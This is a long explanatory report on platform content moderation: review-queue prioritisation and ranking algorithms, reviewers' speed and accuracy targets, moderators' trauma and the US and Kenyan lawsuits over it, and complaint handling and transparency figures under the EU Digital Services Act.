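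Even if priority had put these two reports in front of a reviewer within the hour, the reviewer would probably have left both posts up. When the Board brought the councillor's video to Meta's attention, the company concluded that it broke no rule and did not need an AI label. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, Meta explains that its protection against unwanted manipulated images does not extend to adult public figures. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta says it left the other video up because the rule does not cover false portrayals of someone's conduct. The Board was divided over whether the councillor's video was hate speech.

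Priority also stops speeding up review if too many posts have it. If reviewers can handle 1,000 reports an hour, a priority class that receives 200 an hour gets quick decisions. If AI tools become so common that 1,050 reports an hour qualify, the priority queue develops a growing backlog like the ordinary one, and everything else goes unreviewed. The Board's request will work best if Meta limits priority to AI content that depicts a real person or could cause immediate harm.

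Backlogs can also keep fact-checkers from rating a post. The Oversight Board examined a manipulated video about Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, that had been viewed by about 100,000 people. Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation and showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the video also entered a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never rated it because of the volume of posts, though they had rated similar videos false. Meta closed a user's report without prioritizing it, but a human reviewer considered the appeal and left the post up. The Board agreed that it could stay, with a label warning that it was a high-risk fake. It recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble ones fact-checkers have already rated.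 Judging a near-copy takes less work than investigating a new claim, so this queue could clear many posts quickly.

Labels of that kind also depend on specialists. In a March 2026 decision, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for labelling AI videos only when users disclosed them or a case reached the Content Policy team, which the Board said "occurs infrequently".

The failures in these cases span very different kinds of content. A video of a captive held by the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, went through the same sequence. Users reported it soon after it appeared, but the reports did not get priority and an appeal was closed without review, according to a case summary by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024). These cases do not show how often reports go unread, since the Board mostly hears from people whose reports and appeals have already failed.

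### Methods for ordering the queue

In *QUEST* (2021), Makhijani and colleagues at Facebook combined queueing theory with a computer simulation to look for the best way to run a review system with thousands of reviewers. A simulation can include details that the simple delay formula leaves out, such as reviewers with different skills and workloads that change during the day. A company can also use one to test a new ranking or staffing level without risking a real backlog. Lykouris and Weng cite the paper's data as evidence that arrivals and review capacity both fluctuate considerably in practice.

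A simulation still needs a score to rank posts by. Meta has many models that estimate risk, and their scores are not directly comparable. For example, 90% of the posts that one model scores at 0.8 might break a rule, compared with 60% for another model. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula et al., 2022) describes how Meta combines these scores into a single ranking that gives more weight to the more reliable models.

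Classifiers' reliability changes as users find new ways to break the rules, so their calibration has to change too. Meta updates it with a contextual bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options when the system learns only about the options it picks. The method favors classifiers with few reviewed posts, so that some of their posts reach reviewers and reveal how reliable the classifiers are. The paper reports that this raised Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. That is a large gain for a change in ranking alone, but it does not show whether reviewers also caught more wrongful removals.

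Meta has a separate ranker, called HIPO, for finding removals that are likely to be mistakes. In a decision collected by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the Oversight Board asked Meta to examine whether HIPO should be more sensitive to news reporting. The Board thought Meta often wrongly removed posts covered by the news exception to its rule on dangerous organisations. HIPO is unlikely to rank these posts highly unless it can recognise that the exception might apply.

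Lykouris and Weng, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticise the usual approach of sending posts to reviewers when their estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Their objection is that a post can be close to the line without being uncertain. An invented example makes the point. Score harmful posts above zero and harmless ones below it:

- Every post of type A scores −0.1. The average is very close to zero, but a reviewer would always leave these posts up.
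- Nine in ten posts of type B score −3, and the tenth scores 9. The average is −1.8, so the software leaves them all up, although a reviewer would remove one in ten.

A rule based on average scores sends type A to the reviewers, who change nothing, whereas Lykouris and Weng's method would send type B. Their method estimates the harm that the software's best guess would cause for as long as people keep seeing a post, and compares a weighted version of that estimate with the number of similar posts already waiting. If the weighted estimate is greater, the post joins the queue. When reviewers are free, they take a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

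In effect, the threshold rises during a surge, so that reviewers see only the posts that would benefit most from review, and falls in quiet hours, when they also see less important ones. A fixed threshold admits too many posts during a surge and leaves reviewers with too little to do in quiet hours.

The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much worse a method does on average than an ideal benchmark with the same limited review capacity. Leaving everything to software, or everything to people, can produce regret that grows in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. With the new method, regret grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts attract views for four times as long, the guaranteed limit on regret doubles. The paper also proves that no deterministic method can improve on square-root growth. In simulations, the new method did substantially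 better than rules that ignored congestion.

Software learns only from posts that people review, so it may keep making mistakes about a type of post it doesn't send them. The researchers therefore reserve a place for one post at a time whose main value is what its label would teach the software, and reviewers take that post first. They argue that the benefit-of-the-doubt approach in Meta's bandit paper is too short-sighted because it counts a review's benefit to the present post but not to later ones. Like a random audit, the reserved place can expose some of the software's mistakes, but only on types of post that the software rates as uncertain.

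The mathematics assumes that a human reviewer always judges correctly how harmful a post is. When reviewers repeat the software's errors, as they did with the wampum belt post, sending them the right posts will not be enough to correct those errors.

### Seconds per post

A company can also shorten a queue without raising its wage bill by asking reviewers to work faster. Twenty reviewers who spend 72 seconds on each post complete 1,000 reviews an hour, or 400 posts each in an eight-hour shift without a break. If 1,050 posts arrive each hour, the backlog keeps growing. If the reviewers cut their time to just under 63 seconds a post, they can complete 1,150 an hour, and the average delay in the simple model drops to 36 seconds.

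Former and current reviewers have described such targets at several sites. In *The Trauma Floor*, written for The Verge, Newton (2019) reported that a reviewer at a Facebook review centre in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the contractor Cognizant, might handle up to 400 posts a day. In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for Time, Perrigo (2022) found that the contractor Sama expected reviewers in Nairobi to average 50 seconds per item, even though some videos were much longer. Candie Frazier, a contract reviewer of TikTok videos, alleged in a December 2021 lawsuit that reviewers had at most 25 seconds per video and watched three to ten videos at the same time.

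The companies describe the work differently. Ellen Silver, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote in 2018 that it was a misconception that quotas pushed reviewers into hasty decisions, and said that nobody had to review a set number of posts. Meta told Time that it required its contractors to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support. TikTok declined to discuss the lawsuit but said that it tried to provide a caring working environment. Silver may have been right about formal quotas, but a reviewer who must average 50 seconds per item will get through about 500 items in seven working hours, so the time target has much the same effect as a quota.

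These figures are several years old. Software now handles more of the easy cases, so those left for people should take longer on average, and a time target based on the old mix of cases would be too short. Tiredness matters too, and Meta blamed tired reviewers for part of the failure over the Somali news page in 2025. Speed has also become an issue in reviewers' claims of psychological injury.

### Accuracy as agreement with an auditor

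Speed targets would be dangerous without a check on quality. Newton found that auditors at the Phoenix site marked a sample of each reviewer's decisions right or wrong. The target was 95% accuracy, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Reviewers who lost points sometimes confronted the auditors in person to try to get the points back.

An audit-based score measures how often a reviewer agrees with an auditor. If the auditor misses an exception that allows a post, wrongly removing the post counts as correct, and leaving it up counts as an error even when the reviewer noticed the exception.

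Small audit samples also make individual scores unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions a week and the target is 95% agreement. A reviewer who agrees with the auditor exactly 95% of the time in the long run will miss the target in about 46% of weeks by chance alone. A reviewer who agrees 97% of the time will miss it in roughly one week in five. If reviewers can lose their jobs over low scores, they have good reason to give the answer they expect the auditor to give.

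Scoring can also discourage escalation. A reviewer who sees a violent video that may be evidence of a war crime might be 80% sure that an auditor would mark removal as correct, but only 50% sure that an auditor would accept an escalation. Removing the video is then better for the reviewer's score, even if the platform would much prefer that a specialist look at it. Escalation also takes longer. If writing up an escalation takes four minutes and an ordinary decision takes 72 seconds, ten escalations a day use up the time for 33 ordinary decisions.

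These numbers are invented, and the strength of the effect at a real site depends on how auditors treat escalated cases. Still, the incentive is a bad one, because reviewers are most likely to lose points on the cases where the right answer is least certain.

Companies need some restraint on escalation, because reviewers who could pass on every awkward post without consequence would flood the specialist teams, whose time is scarcer. A better scoring system would let the specialist who receives a case judge whether it was worth sending, and would leave the case out of the reviewer's speed average. It would also exclude posts on which two auditors, working separately, disagree. A reviewer's decision on such a post is weak evidence of their competence, and the disagreement is itself a reason to send the post to someone with more authority.

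## Psychological harm to reviewers and the court cases over it

Human reviewers see some of the most violent and sexually abusive material that people upload, and former reviewers in the United States and Kenya have sued over the psychological harm they say it caused. Most of these claims involve post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive a horrific experience in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it and stay on guard long after the danger has passed. Psychologists use the term secondary traumatic stress for similar symptoms in people who encounter other people's trauma through their work.

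### How automation can concentrate the harm

Software that settles the easy cases reduces the total number of disturbing posts that people have to look at, but it can also increase the number each reviewer sees. Suppose 1,000 posts need a decision and 50 of them are graphic. If software settles 800, including 20 of the graphic ones, reviewers see 30 graphic posts instead of 50. But only 200 posts are left in the queue, so the graphic share rises from 5% to 15%. A reviewer who makes 400 decisions a day would then see 60 graphic posts instead of 20, and the company would need only a fifth as many reviewers.

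The result depends on which posts the software settles. If most of the graphic posts are copies of known videos, matching software might remove 45 of the 50. The other five would make up 2.5% of the queue, and the reviewer would see 10 graphic posts a day, half as many as before.

Some reviewers have described queues filled with disturbing posts. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports the testimony of a Nairobi worker, identified only as MAE, who said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual. A reviewer in an earlier case said that on his first day he watched Boko Haram militants torture five men, make them dig their own graves and kill them. But a company that sorts posts by subject will produce queues like MAE's even without automation. Neither man could compare the mix of posts before and after software took over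 the easy cases, so the idea that automation concentrates harm is plausible but unmeasured.

Better evidence links heavier exposure to worse health. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed about 200 moderators and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma. This is consistent with the content causing the harm, but the researchers questioned the moderators only once, and someone who is already distressed may find more posts disturbing or remember more of them.

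Other features of the job could cause distress too. *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), a call to action by Fairwork, a research project on working conditions, says outsourced data workers barely earn more than the minimum wage once their unpaid overtime and rework are counted. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes a practice called "the bench", in which outsourcing companies suspend workers without pay but expect them to stay on call. To separate the effect of the content from that of the job, researchers would need to compare reviewers with workers who had the same employer, pay and shifts but handled harmless material.

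### Scola v. Facebook

Selena Scola reviewed Facebook posts for nine months as a contract worker. In autumn 2018 she sued Facebook in California, alleging that regularly watching scenes of rape, suicide and murder had given her acute PTSD. She argued that Facebook had failed to protect her and the other reviewers who worked for its contractors.

Facebook agreed in 2020 to settle the reviewers' class action for $52 million. The plaintiffs' statement *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (PR Newswire, 2021) announced the court's final approval in July 2021. According to Gizmodo, the settlement covered 11,250 current and former reviewers. Each would receive at least $1,000, and up to $1,500 more with a diagnosis of PTSD or a related condition. Newton, who had reported on the Phoenix review centre, wrote in The Verge that the settlement covered reviewers in California,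 Arizona, Texas and Florida, and that those who could prove further injury might receive up to $50,000.

Divided equally, the fund would have given each person about $4,600 before lawyers' fees. If therapy costs $150 a session, the $1,000 minimum would pay for six or seven sessions. That is very little for somebody with PTSD, although reviewers without symptoms also received the minimum.

Facebook also had to change reviewers' working conditions. Newton reported that its review software would mute sound by default and could show videos in black and white. Reviewers who regularly saw graphic material would get weekly individual sessions with a licensed mental health professional, and anyone in a crisis would see a counsellor within 24 hours. Contractors would have to screen applicants for emotional resilience. Screening may keep some vulnerable people out of the job, but it can also make a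 reviewer's injury look like personal weakness.

Facebook denied the allegations and accepted no liability in the settlement, Top Class Actions reported. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether a platform owes a duty of care to a contractor's employees, or on whether reviewing had caused anyone's PTSD. A trial could have taken years and required each reviewer to prove what had caused their symptoms, so the plaintiffs had good reason to accept money and treatment sooner. But the settlement gave reviewers in other countries no precedent to rely on.

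Lawyers brought similar claims against other platforms. Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*, an account by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that in 2022 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement with YouTube worth about $4.3 million, plus workplace changes valued at about $3.9 million. The same firm sued TikTok that year.

### What greyscale, blurring and rotation can do

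In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurred images with people doing live review work. They measured reviewers' mood, decision quality and review time before and after the change. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact of the work, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

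Letting reviewers control the blur may solve that problem. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested six versions of a review screen on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the interactive versions, an image stayed blurred until the worker chose to reveal part of it. These designs reduced the emotional impact without making decisions slower or less accurate.

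Both experiments measured how people felt over a short period. PTSD develops over months, and people recruited online for one study don't see such material all day, so the results can't show that either method prevents illness. They are still a good reason to make protective settings the default, since the settings are cheap and seem to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Greyscale and blurring probably protect reviewers least in the cases that classifiers can't settle. A reviewer deciding whether a dark stain is blood may need colour, and one looking for a caption that condemns violence has to see the whole frame. Time targets also discourage reviewers from using these tools. If revealing an image takes five extra seconds, someone who reviews 400 posts a day loses 33 minutes, and a reviewer who is already behind will be tempted to turn the blur off.

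Rotating reviewers between graphic and harmless queues spreads exposure across more people without reducing the total. If ten people each spend one day in ten on the graphic queue, together they see as much as one person who works on it every day. Rotation helps if harm rises faster than exposure, for example because people recover between shifts. If a single terrible video can cause lasting harm, rotation exposes more people to that risk. Employers could test whether rotation helps by introducing it at some sites before others and tracking reviewers' health, including after they leave.

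Counselling is harder to test because an employer can't fairly withhold it from distressed staff. The number of sessions an employer offers doesn't measure their effect, especially if attending them puts reviewers behind on their targets.

### The lawsuits in Nairobi

Kenyan courts have gone further than the Californian court on who is responsible. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that the contractor Sama provided most of Facebook's content review for Africa from Nairobi. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, sued Sama and Meta. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. He also said that Sama had unlawfully fired him for organising protests over working conditions.

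The second case began after Meta decided in January 2023 to stop using Sama for content review. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports both cases, says the reviewers first heard that their jobs were being cut, then learned that Meta was moving the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based contractor that would not hire them. By Foxglove's count, all 260 reviewers lost their jobs, and some of the migrants among them were left without work permits. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) describes how a group of 43 went to court. The number of claimants later grew to 185.

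Meta first argued that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it because it was an American and Irish business that did not employ the reviewers. According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, the courts rejected this argument in stages. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case because it offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there. That June another judge held that Meta was the reviewers' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The court's interim orders, made before any trial, required Sama to keep paying the reviewers and Facebook to provide medical and psychological care. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's challenge and allowed both cases to proceed.

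Meta's software determined which posts a reviewer saw, in what order, and whether they appeared in colour. Sama, the contractor, could hire counsellors and lengthen breaks, but it could not remove a video from the queue. Supplying software does not usually make a customer the employer of a contractor's staff, but the company that controls reviewers' exposure is in the best position to reduce it, which is a strong reason to give it at least part of the responsibility.

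The companies and the reviewers tried to settle in August 2023, with former chief justice Willy Mutunga as mediator. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the talks collapsed that October and that the reviewers' lawyer accused Facebook of insincerity. In December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt of court. The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) also reports Sama's position that it has always followed Kenyan law and provided its employees with mental health services.

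After the appeal ruling, the 185 amended their claim. They each asked for 50 million Kenyan shillings (about $390,000) for mental distress, and for further sums for unfair labour practices and discrimination. According to Business Today's *Complaint Accuses Meta of Underpaying Facebook Employees in Kenya*, they alleged that they were paid about $2.20 an hour, against $18 to $20 for the same work in Europe and the United States. They also said that their medical cover was worth only 50,000 shillings (about $390). Meta, Sama and Majorel denied the claims and said that professionals at the workplace had looked after reviewers' mental health.

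### The medical reports on the Nairobi reviewers

On 4 December 2024 the reviewers' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 claimants had volunteered for assessment. Kanyanya diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 people, and classed about 117 of the 144 (81%) as having severe PTSD.

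Kanyanya saw the reviewers about a year after they had stopped the work. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he said many cried during the sessions and seemed retraumatised by describing what they had seen. They told him they had reviewed graphic content for eight, sometimes ten, hours a day. Many were young people from marginalised areas who had never seen sexual content before they took the job.

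Even if none of the 41 claimants who did not volunteer had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would still be 63%. A psychiatrist assessed the volunteers in person, which makes the diagnoses more informative than answers to an online questionnaire.

The reports are much weaker evidence about reviewers in general. Everyone assessed was suing for compensation, and reviewers who felt well had less reason to join the case. The claimants had also lost their jobs, and some had lost their right to work in the country. Any of this could have worsened their symptoms, and some may have experienced violence before they came to Nairobi. The reports covered only claimants, one year later, so they can't establish the claim Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, made to CNN that the work inflicts lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who does it.

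A fairer test would compare these reviewers with people who had labelled harmless images for Sama in the same city and had also lost their jobs. The psychiatrists would not know which group each person came from. Dismissal and poverty would be the likelier cause if PTSD were about as common in both groups, while a much higher rate among the reviewers would point to the content.

Meta would not comment on the medical reports because of the litigation. It said that its contracts with outsourcing companies set out expectations about counselling, training and pay, and that reviewers could choose to see graphic content blurred or in black and white. The 117 severe cases among 185 claimants are hard to explain if these protections worked as Meta described. Few reviewers may have time to use the viewing settings, and neither Meta's statement nor the reports give figures for how often they used them.

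### Where the cases stood in 2026

The court was due to rule in both Nairobi cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its rulings, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama and the occupational safety authorities to appear for cross-examination. The reviewers dispute Meta's sworn statements that it took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its review system had no surveillance features, Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition.

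By then the cases covered 187 people. The April ruling dealt only with procedure, and the court had not yet decided whether the work had caused the reviewers' illnesses or whether Meta must pay for them. The dispute continued in November, and Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

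The litigation has also become a political issue. Atieno and colleagues report that Sama took its complaint about the lawsuits to Kenya's president. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, describes a separate court challenge by tech workers to a business bill. The workers say the bill followed lobbying by technology companies and was a response to the case against Meta and Sama. Kenya's government has reason to listen to these companies because it is counting on outsourcing for jobs. If one country makes foreign platforms liable, they may send the work to another.

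Moving the work does not remove the problem, though. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that lawyers were preparing claims for people who reviewed Meta's content at a Majorel site in Accra, Ghana. The reviewers described depression, anxiety, insomnia and substance abuse. Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, disputed their account and said it provided psychological support. These allegations are at a much earlier stage than the Kenyan ones, and there are no comparable medical reports or rulings.

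### Is automation the humane answer?

If looking at this material makes people ill, the obvious remedy is to screen it with software instead. Better pay and counselling would make the job more bearable, but only automation can remove most of the exposure.

One objection is that people have to label the examples the software learns from. MAE is one of 30 former Sama workers suing over this kind of labour, in a case reported in August 2026. Each is seeking 100 million shillings. The workers say they classified, transcribed and annotated images and audio for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses that showed bombings, gunfights and strangling. MAE says he had no psychological support and that Sama made him sign a non-disclosure agreement when he protested. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo (2026) found similar allegations in the group's affidavits and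 in internal emails.

Automation still reduces people's exposure to graphic posts, even though people must label some to train the classifier. If they label 10,000 and the classifier then handles a million, they have seen one for every hundred it spares them. But somebody still has to see those 10,000, and labelling continues because users keep finding new ways to break the rules. The people who do it need the same protection as reviewers, but they are easier to overlook when they are called data workers.

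Software also leaves people with the posts that are hardest to judge. A reviewer may have to watch new war footage closely, with sound and in colour, to decide whether an exception applies. If automation succeeded, fewer people would do this work, and a company could afford to give each of them more time, shorter exposure and better treatment, though it might not spend the savings that way.

The objection about jobs has less to do with exposure than with people who are already ill, who can lose their income and medical cover on the same day when a contract ends. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes the largest recent case. Sama said it had tried to keep the work but failed. MAE, who lost his job on 30 April, alleges that the dismissals were meant to frustrate the workers' complaints. It isn't clear that automation had anything to do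 with Meta's decision, but the dismissals affect someone with PTSD the same way whether or not it did.

Stopping automation would therefore protect jobs but expose more people to the material. It would make more sense to automate what software can judge reliably and require platforms to pay for treatment after the job ends. The Scola settlement provided for such treatment to a limited extent by including former reviewers. Kanyanya's patients were still ill a year after leaving, so cover that ends with the job is too short.

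### Reviewers' attempts to organise

Several of the Nairobi workers' demands can't be met by a single contractor, because the platform sets the price, the software and often the pace of the work. In May 2023 more than 150 workers who had reviewed or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI's ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. In April 2025 unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators, also in Nairobi. A cross-border alliance makes sense because a client can move a contract to another country, but the alliance can't force a platform to negotiate.

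Workers in Europe have organised mainly around layoffs. TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, wanted severance pay and longer notice. The following month TikTok announced hundreds of job cuts in London, shortly before moderators there were due to vote on union recognition. The Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of trying to prevent the vote, while TikTok said it was reorganising its moderation and making more use of AI. Strikes put much less pressure on a company that already plans to replace the strikers, so unions in this position can bargain over the terms of layoffs more easily than over the work.

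Confidentiality rules make organising harder still. The 30 former Sama workers filed an exit form that barred them from discussing the company or their work for five years, and they want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreement void. A platform needs to stop reviewers from revealing users' private pictures, but it could do so without forbidding them to describe their hours, their symptoms or the kinds of material they saw. Such broad secrecy also impedes research that could settle how the work affects people, because former reviewers may fear a lawsuit if they take part.

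## The European Union's requirement of human involvement in complaints

After the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to guarantee human review on appeal, and Meta declined. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has since barred platforms from deciding users' complaints by software alone, though they may still remove posts that way.

The Act covers posts that break the law and posts that break only a platform's own rules. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, says that in the first half of 2025 platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms. Complaints are therefore mostly about whether a platform applied its written policy correctly.

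### The route of one removed photograph

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The Act gives a user in this position several ways to respond:

1. Under Article 17, the platform must send a statement of reasons when the restriction takes effect. It has to name the rule and the facts it relied on, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose whether software found the post or decided what to do with it.
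2. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must answer in a timely manner, though the Act sets no number of days. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision.
3. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, with or without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and can charge the user no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.
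4. The user can also go to court at any stage.

People whose reports a platform has rejected can use the same route to argue that a post should come down.

The platform must engage with the dispute body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. A European dispute body is more independent than any of Meta's internal review tiers, but only a court can order Meta to restore a post.

Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users, sided with the photographer and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the dispute began. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, which may be acceptable for a picture in a portfolio but is far too slow for a post announcing next week's demonstration.

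The EU's requirement still allows platforms to remove content without a person first reviewing the classifier's decision. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. For those roughly 98 million uploads, a person would become involved only if the user complained.

### Complaints and reversals in the 2026 reports

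Articles 15 and 42 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how accurate their automated systems are, and how many reviewers they have for each official EU language. Until recently, each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use a common template. These reports cover July to December 2025.

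Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study, compares complaints and staffing at eight social networks. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the accuracy figures that the same eight companies reported. Three of the networks show how far the numbers diverge:

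| July to December 2025 | Facebook | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 6.6 million | 15.4 million | 0.6 million |
| Complaints that led to a reversal | 30% | 46% | 6% |
| Median time to handle a complaint | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours | 104 hours |
| Stated accuracy of automated systems | 100% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Stated precision | 96% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Stated recall | 52% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
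| German-speaking reviewers | 659 (shared with Instagram) | 366 | 43 |
| Polish-speaking reviewers | 126 (shared with Instagram) | 50 | 0 |

Precision is the share of the software's actions that were right, and recall is the share of violations that it found. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right, including decisions to leave posts alone, so Facebook can report 100% accuracy while its software misses almost half the violations. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule. With Facebook's precision and recall, the software would remove 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 permitted posts. That is about 500 mistakes in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy, which rounds to 100%.

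TikTok's software has much better recall than Facebook's and slightly better precision, but lower accuracy. If TikTok took all three figures from one sample, about 96% of the posts in it must have broken a rule, so the company seems to have tested its software mainly on posts it had already flagged. Facebook's figures fit a sample in which at most about 1% of posts broke a rule. Ranking the two companies by accuracy would therefore mostly reflect this difference between their samples.

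### Why the platforms' figures are hard to compare

The reports share a common template, but companies don't all count the same things. The Danish count gives YouTube about 0.4 million complaints and a reversal rate of 27%. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives it 7 million complaints and a rate of 9.6%, apparently because this tally includes advertisements. X's rate of 6% is low partly because 71% of its complaints never reached a decision. The rate was about a fifth among the complaints it did decide.

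Figures for the same company can also change abruptly from one report to the next. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of that year. The number for the second half was 112 million, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the company had counted comments for the first time. Snapchat's figure for user reports of illegal content fell from about 760,000 a month to about 1,000, because the company now counts only reports submitted through a special form.

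Platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, which should allow outsiders to check the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports and found large gaps. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database held about 170,000. X reported 21 million and had submitted none. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no statements as fully automated. If the notices that users receive contain the same information, a user may not learn from the notice that software removed their post, even though the notice is meant to disclose this.

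### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

By Maynard's count, large platforms, shops and search engines that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the half-year and reversed their original decisions in 39% of them. This percentage covers only decisions that drew complaints, so it is not the error rate for all their moderation decisions.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake. Thirty of the 50 wronged users complain, and so do 40 of the other 950. If reviewers judge every complaint correctly, they reverse 30 of 70 decisions, or 43%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. If the platform then makes complaining easier and 60 more users complain without good grounds, the reversal rate falls to 23% even though the classifier has not improved.

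Dividing reversals by all decisions does not give the error rate, because some people with good cases never complain. TikTok's published measures are also hard to reconcile. Its stated precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of its software's actions were wrong. Applied to all 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative, that rate would give 6.2 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed 7.1 million decisions after complaints alone. Some of these reversals probably corrected human mistakes or refusals to act on a report, and TikTok may restore some posts out of leniency. But 2.4% can't be the error rate of TikTok's moderation as a whole.

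### What "supervision" requires

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. On a strict reading, a person must examine every complaint. On a looser one, software could draft all the answers while staff checked a sample. The ban on solely automated decisions favours the strict reading, because software alone would decide the complaints outside the sample. But the word "supervision" suggests that software may do much of the work.

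The number of complaints is a weaker reason for the loose reading than it seems. TikTok received about 84,000 complaints a day, which 210 reviewers could examine if each made 400 decisions a day. If each complaint took five minutes, TikTok would need about 870 people on duty each day, or some 1,200 working five-day weeks, which is a third of the 3,674 moderators it reported for the EU. Those moderators have other work, so this would be expensive, but it is possible.

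The reports do not show how much of this work people do, as the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out. Instagram's median time for handling a complaint was 12 minutes. Its median for acting on users' reports of illegal content, which it says it handled without automation, was 48 hours. The difference suggests that software decides many of the complaints or at least prepares the answers, although legal questions take longer and a well-staffed team can work through complaints quickly.

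The Act does not define "appropriately qualified" either. Language skills surely matter, because the Act requires platforms to report them. Facebook and Instagram together have one reviewer who speaks Maltese, two who speak Latvian and three who speak Estonian. The one Maltese speaker can't be on duty every day and may have made the decision that the user is disputing. X lists nobody who speaks Polish, Dutch or Danish. Even the larger numbers are a poor measure of capacity, since a company can count one person under several languages and need not disclose how many hours anyone works.

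The reviewer's authority also matters, because a platform could satisfy the wording of Article 20(6) with someone who, like Meta's at-scale reviewers, is not allowed to apply some exceptions. A complaint that relied on one of those exceptions would fail.

### What a dispute body found

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 10,200 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It did not see the content in 72% of them. If a platform does not supply the post within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour, but the platform does not have to follow it.

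The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could examine. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up. These cases came from people determined enough to take a dispute outside the platform, so the rates can't represent all decisions either.

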